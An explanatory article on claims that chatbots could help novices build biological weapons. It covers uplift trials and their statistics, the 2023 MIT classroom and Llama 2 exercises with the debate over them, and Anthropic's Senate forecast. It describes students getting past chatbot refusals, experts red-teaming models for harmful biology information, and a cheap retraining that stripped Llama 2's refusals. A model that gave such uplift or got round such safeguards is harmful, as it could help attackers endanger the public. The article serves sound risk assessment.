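# Warnings that chatbots could help build biological weapons, and how uplift studies affected their credibility

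## What uplift is and what a warning about it claims

Since 2023, scientists and heads of AI companies have warned that large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, could help people without scientific training build biological weapons. In January 2024, the research institute RAND published a study in which people played attackers, and found no statistically significant difference between attack plans written with and without a model. The same month, OpenAI described a trial of GPT-4 with experts and students in *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), and reported "at most a mild uplift". The think tank ITIF, in *The Shift in Rhetoric on AI and Biothreats* (2024), took these results to mean that experts had studied the matter more closely and changed their minds. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus thought the warning still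 stood, because nothing about GPT-4 could show that GPT-5 would not enable someone to build a biological weapon.

The warning that chatbots could help people build biological weapons combines several claims, and the studies tested only some of them. Much of the disagreement comes from treating these claims as one.

### Help as a difference between two groups

Uplift is how much better people do at a task with a language model than with the resources they would otherwise have. Researchers measure it by comparing people who use the model with people who don't. The comparison group is usually an internet-only baseline, whose members can search the web but can't use a language model. For *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who had run or were running such studies. Nearly all the studies were randomized controlled trials, which assign people to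 groups at random so that talent and motivation should be spread about evenly between them.

A chatbot's own test score doesn't show how much uplift it gives, so researchers have to compare people who use it with people who don't. Suppose a chatbot answers 90 out of 100 hard laboratory-planning questions correctly, and researchers put the same questions to novices, people with little or no laboratory training. If novices with only the web get 70 right on average and novices with the chatbot get 72, the uplift is two points, because the answers were already on the web and people found them. If the web-only novices instead get 15 and the others get 60, the chatbot group scores four times as high, an uplift of 45 points, though the chatbot's own score is still 90.

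We cannot even tell from the chatbot's score how well its users will do, because people sometimes ask the wrong question or distrust a good answer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), Zhang, Knight and colleagues gave novices biology problems to solve entirely on a computer ("in silico") and found that the models working alone often outscored the novices using them.

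Researchers can report uplift as a difference or as a ratio. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) prefer the ratio, which is performance with the model divided by performance without it. A ratio makes different kinds of tasks easier to compare, but it can mislead when success is rare. A rise from 1 success in 100 to 3 in 100 triples the success rate but adds only two percentage points. If nobody succeeds unaided, the ratio becomes infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a sign that the model has made something new possible. The two success rates themselves are the safest guide for a reader, but often only one is available. Vaccaro and colleagues complain that companies' reports on red-teaming, in which testers try to draw harmful output from a model, rarely include a group working with ordinary search.

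*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) uses the term "marginal risk" for the risk that a model adds beyond what existing technology, or some other reference point, already allows. Marginal risk depends not only on uplift but also on how many people would try to do harm, what else would stop them, and how bad the outcome would be. A model could give novices a great deal of help with a step that has never held an attacker back and still add almost no risk.

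Both terms depend on a baseline, and the baseline changes over time. Search engines now put AI-written answers above their results, so researchers have to block those answers to keep a web-only group free of AI. A practitioner whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed called the longer-term difficulty a "boiling frog" problem. If each new model is compared only with last year's, every gain may look small even as the gains add up to a large change in what novices can do compared with before chatbots existed.

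### From an answer to a working result

A person with the right information may still lack a workable plan or the ability to carry one out. OpenAI's trial scored information, and RAND's study scored plans. Matthew Walsh (2024) wrote in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that both teams might have overstated their results. RAND had concluded that the models "do not increase the risk" of a biological attack, though its researchers had studied only planning. The same limit applies to warnings, since a chatbot can write a good plan without making anyone able to carry it out.

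Getting from a plan to a result depends largely on tacit knowledge, which is practical know-how that people learn by doing and find hard to put into words. *Restricted science* (Ben Ouagrham-Gormley and Fye, 2014) describes two scientists at the J. Craig Venter Institute who did the same delicate procedure at the same bench with the same materials. One got 2,000 successes and the other got 20, although the less successful scientist thought he was copying his colleague exactly.

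Full written instructions have not always been enough, even for trained professionals. In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley describes a Soviet weapon that one institute designed and another site had to produce. The second site received extensive protocols and samples but could not make the weapon until the designers came to work alongside its staff. The transfer took five years.

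Sandbrink (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse*, distinguishes several kinds of tacit knowledge. He expects AI to do little to lower the barrier posed by muscle memory, such as a steady hand with a pipette, at least until laboratory robots improve. But a good AI assistant might supply know-how that is tacit only because nobody wrote it down, or that is scattered across more specialisms than one person can master. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley is much more doubtful. She argues that people without basic skills cannot tell good advice from bad, and that part of a successful team's knowledge is held collectively and is lost when the team breaks up.

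Her cases come mostly from state programmes, although *Barriers to Bioweapons* finds the same constraints in smaller efforts, including that of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo. All of them predate chatbots. Newer evidence suggests that tacit knowledge is an uneven barrier. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in a wet lab, where people handle biological material. One hands-on task was supposed to be hard because it required tacit knowledge, yet 55% of the novices with only the web managed it. Very few people in either group completed the full sequence of core tasks. The claim that tacit knowledge will stop novices therefore needs testing task by task, as does the claim that a chatbot will teach them.

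### What a null result rules out

Two groups will almost always differ a little by luck, so researchers calculate how often a gap at least as large as theirs would occur if the model had no effect. By convention, they call the gap statistically significant if this would happen less than 5% of the time. A null result is a finding of no significant difference. It means that luck could explain the gap, but the model may still have an effect.

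How much a null result tells us depends on the study's statistical power, the chance that it detects an effect of a given size if the effect is real. Suppose a chatbot truly doubles novices' success at some task, from 10% to 20%. A trial with 25 people in each group would still produce a null result about five times in six. With 200 people in each group, its power would rise to about 80%. At that level, as Pawel, Heyard and colleagues (2024) point out in *Replication of null results*, one trial in five still misses a real effect. Low power is most a problem for laboratory trials, because they are expensive and few novices succeed. Hong and colleagues note that before their own trial, public studies of hands-on work were rare, and were very short or had at most ten participants.

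Scientists, too, often mistake "not significant" for "no effect." In *Nonsignificance misinterpreted as an effect's absence in psychology*, Murphy, Merz and colleagues (2025) examined 599 psychology articles that discussed a non-significant finding and estimated that between 76% and 85% of such articles make this mistake. Halsey (2025) explains in *Saying 'no' with confidence* that an ordinary significance test can provide evidence of an effect but never evidence that there is none.

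In an equivalence test, researchers decide beforehand how large an effect would have to be to matter, then check whether their data rule out an effect that large. Vaccaro and colleagues want uplift studies to use this method and to have 95% power to detect the smallest effect that would raise safety concerns, because they consider overlooking a dangerous model worse than raising a false alarm.

Null results are still informative, though defenders of the warnings sometimes treat them as worthless. If 20 people succeed with the web alone and 22 with the chatbot in the earlier example of a trial with 200 people in each group, the data fit anything from a loss of about five percentage points to a gain of about seven. That result would be evidence against a claimed gain of twenty points but would be consistent with a gain of five.

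### Four claims a warner can make

One practitioner told Paskov and colleagues that people keep mixing up how well users do with AI now and how well they would do a few years after a model's launch, once they had learned to use it. Warnings are even more ambiguous, because the person giving one may be claiming that today's model helps, that a model with some named ability would help, that such a model will exist by some date, or that attacks will follow.

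The claim about today's model is the easiest to test. A trial of that model is evidence against the claim if it covers the step where the person who gave the warning said the model would help, and if it is precise enough to exclude a worrying amount of help. One trial rarely settles the question, because researchers have to pick one route to harm to study, and finding no uplift there doesn't rule it out on other routes.

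A conditional claim ("a model that could do this would help") needs a different test, because only a model that has the ability can show the claim to be wrong. Marcus has a point here, and *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) makes a similar one in general terms: results for GPT-4 may not hold for later versions. But someone who issues a warning without ever naming the ability can answer every null result by pointing to the next model. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) ask AI companies to state which test results would rule a dangerous capability in or out, and what would falsify their conclusions. It seems fair to ask the same of people who issue warnings.

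Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, defines the threshold for his warning in advance. It requires a controlled trial in which AI enables an additional 10% of people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering to make a virus in a laboratory, and a panel of experts that judges AI-assisted attack plans satisfactory. He estimates that if AI met this threshold and nobody added safeguards, the yearly chance of an epidemic started by a lone attacker would rise from 0.15% to 1.0%. People can dispute the numbers, but they can tell whether a given model has met the threshold.

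A dated forecast is wrong if the date passes and no model has the ability. If the forecaster defined the ability as a score on a test, anyone can check by running the test, but if the forecaster defined it as helping novices, checking requires a trial with novices. A forecast of "soon" can't be proved wrong because it has no deadline. A null result for today's model is only indirect evidence about a forecast, since anyone who believed that models were already halfway to the ability should now expect the rest to take longer. A forecast can also miss its date while the conditional claim behind it remains true.

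Claims that harm will follow are the hardest to test against events. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) puts the modern base rate of successful sophisticated biological attacks at effectively zero, so estimates rely heavily on specialists' judgement. Righetti's 90% range for the higher-risk case runs from 0.15% to 13% a year. At his central figure of 1.0%, ten years without such an epidemic would still be about 90% likely, compared with more than 98% at the lower rate, so a decade without one would barely help distinguish between the two rates. Safeguards that companies adopted because of the warning could also prevent the harm and make the warning look mistaken. Better evidence comes from testing each step separately, such as whether novices can do the laboratory work and whether existing controls catch those who try.

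### Credibility

A warner's credibility here means both how much listeners should rely on that person's next claim and how much they do. How much they should rely on it depends on how accurate the person's earlier claims were, as worded, and on whether the next claim is of the same kind. Someone who is good at judging which abilities would be dangerous may be very bad at predicting when they will appear. How much listeners do rely on it depends on what they remember of the earlier claims, which tends to be the headline.

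Since the 1980s, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley writes, biosecurity analysts have warned that one innovation after another would remove the need for expertise. People who have heard this before will discount new warnings, and they have some reason to if each earlier warning assumed that attackers mainly lacked information. They have less reason to ignore a trial that measures how well novices can do hands-on work.

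Listeners can also partly revise their estimate of the risk. One of the researchers behind the trial by Hong and colleagues wrote, in a personal post published by METR (2026), a group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, that the null result had surprised most experts and that several people had lowered their estimates of current risk "somewhat". The researcher still urged AI companies to build safeguards before a trial showed an urgent need for them. ITIF had earlier taken the 2024 results as a lesson about the dangers of regulating too early.

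## The MIT classroom and Llama 2 exercises of 2023

Before January 2024, people looking for an experiment on chatbots and biological weapons often cited a one-hour classroom exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer there, had conceived it. A few months later, he and a larger team ran another exercise with Llama 2, an open-weight model, which means that anyone can download its parameters and its maker, Meta, can't control what people then do with it. Neither exercise included a group that used only the web. In November 2023, a pseudonymous blogger wrote a long critique focused on that gap, and some of the researchers answered it.

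### An hour with the chatbots

*Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, 2023) describes an exercise in MIT's course "Safeguarding the Future" in which students and instructors tried to get chatbots to guide them towards a virus that could cause a pandemic. The students had no technical background in the life sciences, though they had already heard experts discuss deliberate pandemics. Participants split into three groups of three or four, and anyone with graduate training in the sciences sat out. Each group had one hour and shared one computer, with GPT-4 (limited to 25 questions), GPT-3.5, Bing, Bard and several open models. Students could also use search engines on their own devices.

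Each group reported back at the end of the hour, and the authors based the paper on those reports. Between them, the chatbots had named four viruses, outlined how scientists produce such viruses, pointed to published protocols, and advised on obtaining materials and expert help. One group met no refusals, and the other two got past the few they met. The authors judged the advice mostly sound. They wrote that the protocols were the ones an expert would have chosen, but that the chatbots had missed an essential requirement for one of the viruses.

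They concluded from this that chatbots would make pandemic-causing viruses widely accessible, even to people with little or no laboratory training, as soon as scientists credibly identified such viruses. Later in the paper, they wrote that chatbots "cannot yet walk non-experts through the process of reliably causing new pandemics". They attributed this mainly to the state of virology, and much less to the limits of the chatbots, because none of the four viruses seemed especially likely to cause a pandemic today. They wanted outside experts to evaluate any new model larger than GPT-3 before its public release. They also wanted DNA manufacturers to screen every order, and developers to remove from training data the most dangerous publications, which they estimated made up less than 1% of PubMed, an index of biomedical research.

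Soice and colleagues acknowledged that this was a "qualitative classroom exercise", with no detailed records and no replication beyond the three groups. Nobody scored the students' plans. The exercise gives no estimate of uplift because no group used only search engines, which would have shown how much students could find without chatbots. It does give decent evidence that the safeguards of early 2023 did little to stop such questions, since that finding doesn't require a comparison group.

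The authors' claims about laboratory work were the least supported by their evidence. The students had no time to ask a chatbot to take them through a protocol, but the authors thought this hardly mattered because the published instructions were so detailed. The Soviet case that Ouagrham-Gormley describes is a reason to doubt this, because written protocols were not enough even for professionals.

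### Llama 2 with and without its refusals

The second exercise was about what happens to a model's safeguards once the public can download it. For *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access*, Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues (2023) recruited 17 people around Boston, from complete non-experts to graduate students in synthetic biology. The participants spent one to three hours trying to work out how to obtain a virus from a past pandemic. The researchers had picked one that they thought had about a 95% chance of failing to spread if released now.

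Each participant questioned two versions of Llama 2 side by side. The authors called Meta's own version "Base" and the other, which outside developers had retrained to stop refusing requests, "Spicy". Participants had to state their pretended murderous intentions openly. The authors expected Base to refuse such blatant requests about as reliably as a well-protected future model would refuse any dangerous request, so its refusals could stand in for future safeguards.

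Eleven of the 17 followed these instructions closely. Base almost always refused their requests, while Spicy almost always tried to answer. The retraining had cost about $200, whereas the authors estimated that Meta had spent several million dollars training Llama 2. This is good evidence that others can remove a model's refusals once its developer releases the weights. On this point the authors had the right comparison, which was the same underlying model with and without its refusals.

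The researchers had no such comparison to measure how much the model helped. They privately drew up a checklist of the key information needed for each route to the virus, then marked the participants' chat logs against it. No participant got enough information to succeed by any route, although one came very close. Several concluded that someone with suitable laboratory skills could obtain the virus. Llama 2 also invented citations and facts, which wasted much of the participants' time.

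The authors asked Spicy themselves about every item participants had missed, and got the information each time. They reported that the model could guide a user along the easiest route in 30 minutes if the user could recognise and ignore wrong answers. A novice may not be able to do that. An expert who knows what to ask can show what a model contains, but Zhang and colleagues later found that novices often scored lower with a model than the model did alone.

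The checklist would have made a fair test easy. The team could have given the same task and the same hours to people with only a search engine, and marked their notes against the same list. The comparison would have given a very rough estimate of uplift, because there were only 17 participants and their backgrounds were so mixed.

Gopal and colleagues wrote that current models "arguably have not yet crossed the threshold" at which free release does more harm than good, but that "future models will." They proposed making developers who release a model's weights, or fail to keep them secure, liable for any resulting catastrophe, whoever causes it. Developers would also have to carry insurance priced according to what the model could do.

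### The box at the White House

*AI-Made Bioweapons Are Washington's Latest Security Obsession* (Bloomberg Law, 2024) describes how Rocco Casagrande, a biochemist and former United Nations weapons inspector, showed officials a black box slightly bigger than a Rubik's Cube that he had carried onto the White House grounds. It held a dozen test tubes of ingredients that could start a pandemic if someone assembled them correctly, and a chatbot had supplied the recipe. *The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap* (Hersman and Nelson, 2026) dates the visit to 2023 and places it in the Eisenhower Executive Office Building, next to the West Wing.

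Accounts differ on who consulted which chatbot. Bloomberg reported that the chatbot gave the recipe to Casagrande. In *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026), the New York Times reported that Esvelt asked ChatGPT for help, received accurate instructions, put the unassembled pieces into the tubes and packed the box, which a colleague then took to the meeting. Hiebert, in *AI Is Reviving Fears Around Bioterrorism. What’s the Real Risk?*, names Anthropic's Claude instead. The New York Times version is probably the most reliable because it gives the most detail and Esvelt was one of its sources.

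In that version, the person asking the questions was a genetic engineer who had spent years warning about synthetic biology. He could tell right answers from wrong ones, as the user had to in the 30-minute run with Llama 2. The demonstration is some evidence that a 2023 chatbot could give correct advice and that an expert could gather the pieces. It didn't test a novice or compare the chatbot with a web search, and nobody assembled anything. Hiebert nevertheless wrote that the demonstration "confirmed" that anyone online could now conceivably make a weapon of mass destruction.

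### Would people have found it anyway?

By the autumn of 2023, much of the argument was about whether companies should be free to release model weights. Semafor reported in *AI-assisted bioterrorism is top concern for OpenAI and Anthropic* that biological weapons kept coming up as a reason for caution about open models, an argument that continued into 2024. In *Propaganda or Science*, 1a3orn (2023) checked every citation on biological risk in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, an influential policy paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, and concluded that none gave good evidence for restricting open models.

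The essay starts from two requirements for anyone who wants to restrict a model because of the information it gives. Under the "principle of substitution", they should show that people can't easily get the same information elsewhere. Stopping a chatbot from explaining gunpowder is pointless when an encyclopedia does it. Under the "blocker principle", they should show that a lack of information is what holds attackers back. The main obstacle to building an atomic bomb is getting refined uranium, so governments control the uranium and leave the physics textbooks alone. If information made up only 0.1% of the difficulty of building a biological weapon, a chatbot could remove at most that 0.1%.

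These are close to the two parts of marginal risk, which are how much help a model adds and whether that help comes at a step that matters. 1a3orn was plainly right about the first part for both MIT exercises. In the comments below the essay, a co-author of the Llama 2 paper agreed that a group restricted to Google would have made the study substantially more rigorous. The team had considered one beforehand and decided against it "for various reasons". The co-author accepted that, without such a group, the paper did not support the assumption that current open models significantly raised the risk from non-experts.

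Gopal and colleagues had tried to answer the objection in their paper. They wrote that they were not claiming the information was unavailable elsewhere, only that chatbots make it quicker to find and easier to understand, and that "Ease and apparent feasibility impact behavior." 1a3orn replied by rewriting their paragraph with "Google search" in place of language models and "print journal articles" in place of the internet. The new version makes as much sense as the original, but hardly anyone would take it as a case for outlawing search engines.

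The parody shows that the argument includes no estimate of how much convenience affects what people attempt. Convenience surely has some effect, and search engines may have helped a few would-be attackers too, but a case for restricting chatbots needs some idea of how large the effect is. 1a3orn hadn't measured it either. The essay's claim that most of the alarming material was "extremely easy to locate online" rested on a handful of searches by someone who had just read the paper and knew what to look for.

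The second principle led to a better exchange. The Llama 2 author argued that a chatbot is useful because it works as a cheap expert tutor. The author recalled that newcomers to a synthetic biology laboratory ask which procedure will tell them whether the last step worked, and seldom ask how to hold a pipette. A chatbot, the author argued, can answer the first kind of question as well as a senior student can. The author also invited sceptics to bet that language models would have roughly no effect on biology research over the next three to ten years, and asked anyone who refused the bet to explain why weapons should be different.

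1a3orn thought the bet supported the opposite conclusion. If the dangerous help is ordinary laboratory advice, models that stay on a company's servers will give it too, because nearly all such questions sound innocent, and a rule about releasing weights would not stop them. Another commenter pointed out that paper and electric light also help anyone who works in a laboratory. 1a3orn's argument is a strong objection to restricting open models in particular, but it does not rebut the warning about chatbots in general. Testing whether a chatbot tutor gets novices past the hard steps needed a laboratory trial, and neither side had one to cite.

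### One exercise, many citations

1a3orn sorted the policy paper's sources on biology into background material, statements from AI companies, and papers that looked like science. 1a3orn counted Anthropic's statements, including the Senate testimony of its chief executive, Dario Amodei, as "more than zero evidence", but objected that outsiders couldn't see the data behind them. The two papers that looked like science were the report on the MIT classroom and Sandbrink's paper, which contains no experiment and leaves open whether chatbots teach such topics better than search engines do.

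The policy paper cited that report twice, and also cited a statement from the group Helena Biosecurity that itself cited the report. Sandbrink cited it too. An overview of catastrophic risks from the Center for AI Safety cited it for the claim that chatbots could give step-by-step instructions for making the deadliest known pathogens. These citations all led back to the same hour of classroom work, though a reader counting footnotes would have seen several sources.

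The overview also claimed more than the classroom report could support. Soice and colleagues call one of the two pathogens that the overview names "strictly inaccessible to non-scientists", and say that the students ran out of time before asking a chatbot to take them through a protocol. The overview left out these qualifications.

1a3orn's essay overstates its case at the start by claiming that everything apart from Anthropic's statements "ultimately rests" on the classroom exercise. OpenAI's testers had examined GPT-4 separately, and Sandbrink reasoned from the history of failed weapons programmes. The essay's closing claim, that "a surprising number" of the citations lead back to one bad experiment, is fair. 1a3orn also slipped in treating the policy paper as representative partly because AI policy people had praised it. A commenter noticed that all four of those people were among its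 authors. One of them said in the discussion that the criticism of the paper's biology sources, and of how strongly it had put its case, was valid.

### Today's models or tomorrow's

The most common defence was that 1a3orn had attacked a claim nobody was making. Several commenters said the warnings concerned future models, and one wrote that "nobody serious" thought current systems were enough to create a significant risk. The Llama 2 author similarly conceded the point about current models but maintained that more capable open models with fewer errors would widen access to dangerous viruses.

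This defence doesn't work for the classroom paper, which made a claim about the models of the day. Soice and colleagues wrote in the present tense that intelligent students with no relevant background "can use LLM chatbots" to guide them through identifying and acquiring known pandemic viruses. Their one major condition was that scientists first had to identify a sufficiently dangerous virus, and none had yet been identified. On their account, the next discovery in virology could create the danger even if chatbots got no better than those of June 2023. The exercise had no comparison group, so it could not support that claim.

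Gopal and colleagues were more careful. They put "future" in the title and said that current models had arguably not crossed the line. But they defended the usefulness of "current - and especially future" models against the complaint about Google, and wrote that their results "demonstrate" that sufficiently capable future models will help people cause pandemics, which an experiment on Llama 2 can't demonstrate. They planned to simulate later models by extrapolating from Llama 2 towards greater completeness and accuracy, but this assumes the improvement that the warning is about. That assumption was reasonable in 2023, and models have since improved enormously, but it was based on the general trend in AI, not on evidence from the 17 participants.

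1a3orn asked why the team had run an experiment if the argument was theoretical. The author replied that policy audiences often didn't find it obvious that chatbots could help non-experts, and that the point would have been less clear to them if the paper had only reported that experts had got a model to guide them along a route. The author took the blame for communicating some of this badly. The explanation is believable, but it means the exercise was partly an illustration, while other people were citing its predecessor as a finding.

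Gopal and colleagues also offered no test that could count against their warning about future models. They named no score or ability at which open release would become too dangerous, and no date. They left that judgment to the insurance market, expecting insurers to charge more as models became more capable, and developers to hire outside evaluators to keep their premiums down. This avoided guessing at a threshold, but readers in 2023 could not tell from it whether the next model, or the one after it, would be too dangerous to release openly.

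The policy paper raised the same problem in another form. Commenters quoted a footnote saying that its authors "do not claim that existing models are already too risky" and make no predictions about the next generation. 1a3orn admitted paying too little attention to the difference between current and future models, then quoted an earlier page that calls it prudent to assume the next generation could be capable enough to bring about extreme risks. Advising caution doesn't require a prediction, but it does require some reason to worry about this particular danger, and for biology the policy paper relied on the uncontrolled classroom exercise. As 1a3orn observed, the footnote taken literally reduces the recommendation to not releasing a model when the risks outweigh the benefits, which nobody disputes.

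1a3orn was careless in turn about what the other side wanted. The essay refers to banning and "criminalizing" open models, and commenters objected that the Llama 2 paper proposes only liability and insurance. "Criminalizing" had some basis, since the paper's summary includes "severe criminal penalties" for releasing weights without insurance. A developer whose model offered no feasible path to catastrophe would pay nothing for the insurance. 1a3orn thought the scheme would still amount to a ban, and that a similar rule in 1995 would have wiped out open-source software. Whether it would amount to a ban depends on whether insurers could sensibly price the risk of a pandemic.

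### Evidence too dangerous to publish

An employee of SecureBio, the biosecurity organisation where Soice and Esvelt both worked, agreed in the same discussion that none of the papers showed current models raising the risk. But the employee thought the critique overlooked that people who work on biological threats often hold evidence they consider too dangerous to share, such as a realistic route by which a non-expert could make a particular virus. Outsiders can't understand the field's views without allowing for this, the employee argued, but acknowledged that they also can't point out the mistake when someone misreads a secret example.

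1a3orn answered that an organisation asking for laws based on secret information has to be "absolutely above reproach" in everything it does make public. 1a3orn said it should state what would prove it wrong and pay informed opponents to examine the case with it. The employee replied that democracies already rely on what intelligence agencies know when they make laws about nuclear secrets. Another commenter brought up Iraq's supposed weapons of mass destruction.

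Gopal and colleagues sensibly redacted the routes on their checklist and withheld the full chat logs, offering more of them case by case to people with a legitimate interest. But secrecy doesn't explain the missing comparison group, because a team can publish how many items each group found without naming the items. The Llama 2 author said the redactions might make it possible to run a search-only group after publication, since the paper hadn't revealed the answers. RAND and OpenAI published comparisons of this kind within three months. In *Written Statement by Rocco Casagrande, PhD, Executive Chair of Gryphon Scientific*, submitted to a Senate forum in December 2023, Casagrande said his firm had been working with model developers since February, and that the work included controlled experiments.

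### A revised paper and a shared funder

Two of the charges concerned good faith. According to 1a3orn, critics of the first version of the Llama 2 paper complained that the team had trained Spicy further on published virology papers and then blamed the model for what it had learned from them. In the second version, dated 1 November, Gopal and colleagues state that this extra training, which cost about $20, "did not appreciably increase the accuracy or capabilities" of the model, but they give no scores for the model with and without it. 1a3orn was right that a claim that answers a criticism so neatly should come with evidence. The claim may well be true, since a cheap round of training often teaches a model little. 1a3orn added that, if so, it favours open release, because developers could leave virology out of the original training and expect users to struggle to add it back, though one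 $20 attempt is weak evidence for that too.

1a3orn also criticised the source of the funding. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker, had funded most of the organisations in the citation chain. 1a3orn listed at least $5 million for the Centre for the Governance of AI, at least $4 million for the Center for AI Safety and about $1.4 million for SecureBio, and Gopal and colleagues acknowledge Open Philanthropy's support. 1a3orn offered two explanations for the missing control groups: either the funder wanted to know the answer and the researchers happened to leave them out, or the funder "got what they paid for", which was studies good enough for a footnote in a policy paper.

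Commenters who knew the funder doubted the second explanation. One had worked for a year and a half at an organisation funded by Open Philanthropy and could recall only one project that the funder had initiated. The same commenter noted that Open Philanthropy had also supported the Future of Humanity Institute, and 1a3orn cites a researcher from that institute for the view that knowledge is not the main obstacle to biological weapons. 1a3orn made the ending more tentative and accepted that an explanation involving less intent was reasonable. The shared funding is a good reason to want a study from somebody else, but nothing in the exchange shows that it shaped a result.

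1a3orn had also accused the funder of paying for research that would give the same result whatever the truth was. That goes too far, because the students would have had little to report if the chatbots had refused every question or given nonsensical answers. But neither exercise could have shown that the chatbots answered well and still added nothing to a web search, which was the possibility the critics most wanted tested.

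## Dario Amodei's forecast to the US Senate, July 2023

In July 2023, between the two MIT exercises, Dario Amodei told a US Senate Judiciary subcommittee that he saw a substantial risk that within two to three years AI systems would be able to supply all the expertise whose absence keeps most people from making a biological weapon. Amodei runs Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, and he testified alongside the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. He based the forecast on six months of work with specialists, but Anthropic published very little of that work.

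### The wording

The forecast takes up only a few sentences of the *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (2023), dated 25 July. Amodei began with the barrier to using biology to cause harm. He wrote that some steps involve knowledge that "cannot be found on Google or in textbooks" and require specialised expertise, but he didn't name any of the steps. If he was right, this answers the objection about search engines that 1a3orn raised a few months later.

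Amodei then said that the models of the day could fill in some of the harder steps, "but incompletely and unreliably", and called this the "first, nascent signs of risk". This claim is modest enough that a study finding little uplift from the models of 2023 would not contradict it.

Amodei said that "a straightforward extrapolation" to the systems Anthropic expected in two to three years suggested "a substantial risk" that AI would be able to "fill in all the missing pieces" if "appropriate guardrails and mitigations ...". He said this "could greatly widen the range of actors" with the technical capability for a large-scale attack. He was forecasting what people would be able to do, and did not estimate how many would try.

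Anthropic's guardrails made Claude less likely to answer dangerous questions and helped the company catch people who asked them, but they did not remove all the dangerous information from the model. A public chatbot that refused every such question in 2026 would therefore not show that the forecast was wrong. Testers would have to switch the safeguards off first. One company's safeguards also couldn't meet the forecast's condition for every developer. Amodei warned that bad actors might steal a model or repurpose an open one, and outside developers soon repurposed Llama 2.

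### The extrapolation

Explaining part of his reasoning about the pace of change, Amodei wrote that the power of an AI system is roughly the product of the number of chips used to train it, the speed of those chips and the effectiveness of the algorithms. He wrote that the number of chips was growing two- to fivefold a year, chip speed was doubling every one to two years, and algorithmic efficiency was doubling every year. Together, his figures imply growth in power of about 6 to 20 times a year, which compounds to 32 to 400 times over two years and about 180 to 8,000 times over three.

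Nobody can tell from such a number how many difficult steps a model will be able to fill in. To forecast that, Amodei needed a second curve relating a model's power to its success on those steps. Anthropic reported signs that larger models did better, so it seems to have had the beginnings of such a curve, but it published no figures. The last few steps might also be much harder than the first few. In the autumn, *Why AI-assisted bioterrorism became a top concern for OpenAI and Anthropic* (Matsakis, 2023) quoted Ben Ouagrham-Gormley making a general version of this objection. She said that people project new technologies forward "as though their development was linear and straightforward" and forget the difficulties of those who have to use them.

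The AI part of Amodei's extrapolation was reasonable, and models did keep improving very fast. Much less public evidence supported the part about biology.

### July 2025 to July 2026

Counting from the hearing, "2-3 years" means July 2025 to July 2026. Amodei widened that range slightly when he answered questions. According to the official record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), he said that to focus people's minds on the biological risks he would "target 2025, 2026, maybe even some chance of 2024". He was talking about both when rules had to be ready and when the danger might arrive, so it would be unfair to hold him to 2024.

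On a narrow reading, the forecast came true if some model available by July 2026 could, with its safeguards off, reliably help with all the difficult steps. Anthropic could check this by repeating its 2023 tests. Amodei's phrase about "technical capability" can also be read more broadly, to mean that people without the expertise must be able to use the help. Only a trial in which novices do laboratory work can show whether they can.

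The forecast was wrong on both readings if the best models of July 2026 still failed at some of the steps. On the broader reading, it was also wrong if the models got every step right but novices got no further with them than with the web. Amodei returned to the subject in an essay in January 2026, halfway through the forecast's window.

The phrase "substantial risk" makes the forecast harder to score. If Amodei meant one chance in three, he thought the deadline would probably pass without such a model, and its absence would be only weak evidence against his forecast. But later in the hearing he said the biological risks were "likely to come in 2 to 3 years", which suggests better than even odds. He could have avoided the problem by giving a probability. He could also have promised to publish, in July 2026, how the newest model scored on the tests Anthropic already had.

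### More than 150 hours with experts

Anthropic described the study the day after the hearing in *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023). Over six months, biosecurity experts had spent more than 150 hours trying to get harmful biological information out of the company's model. They used a secure interface to a version without the monitoring and enforcement tools that protected the public one. Anthropic also developed quantitative tests of what the model could do. Matsakis reported that the company had hired Gryphon Scientific, Casagrande's firm, to do the red-teaming.

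The model sometimes produced accurate, detailed, expert-level knowledge. This was infrequent in most of the areas the team studied, but happened more often in others. Anthropic thought a model without safeguards could help a malicious person work faster than with the internet alone, and do some tasks they otherwise could not. It called both effects "likely small today, but growing relatively fast". It also found that fairly simple changes in training reduced the harmful answers, and that filters made it harder to collect the long chain of correct answers an attacker would need.

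The comparison with the internet seems to have been a judgement by the people involved. Near the end of the post, Anthropic listed measuring the speed-up against "for example, a search engine" among the experiments it still wanted to run. Like the MIT exercises, the study behind the Senate testimony apparently lacked a measured comparison with the internet, although its testers were far more expert and had much more time.

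To check the forecast, an outsider would have needed the list of difficult steps, the model's scores on them, the scores of smaller models, and access to a version without safeguards. Anthropic provided none of these and called the details of its findings "highly sensitive". That is a good reason to withhold the list, because a document showing which of the hardest steps a chatbot can already solve would help an attacker. As with the Llama 2 checklist, the same reason does not apply to the scores. Anthropic could have reported, for example, that a small model managed 3 of 20 steps and a larger one 7, which would have let readers judge the extrapolation.

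Amodei offered a private briefing to any senator who wanted one. He wrote that Anthropic had already briefed government officials and private research institutes, "all of whom found our results disquieting". Their reaction is some evidence, since they had presumably seen more than the public had, but the account came from Anthropic and doesn't show that they had checked how the results were obtained. When Matsakis asked about the findings in November, Anthropic declined to say more. Casagrande told her that the models were "a lot more capable than I thought they would be" at science, but his firm had done the testing, so he was not an independent judge.

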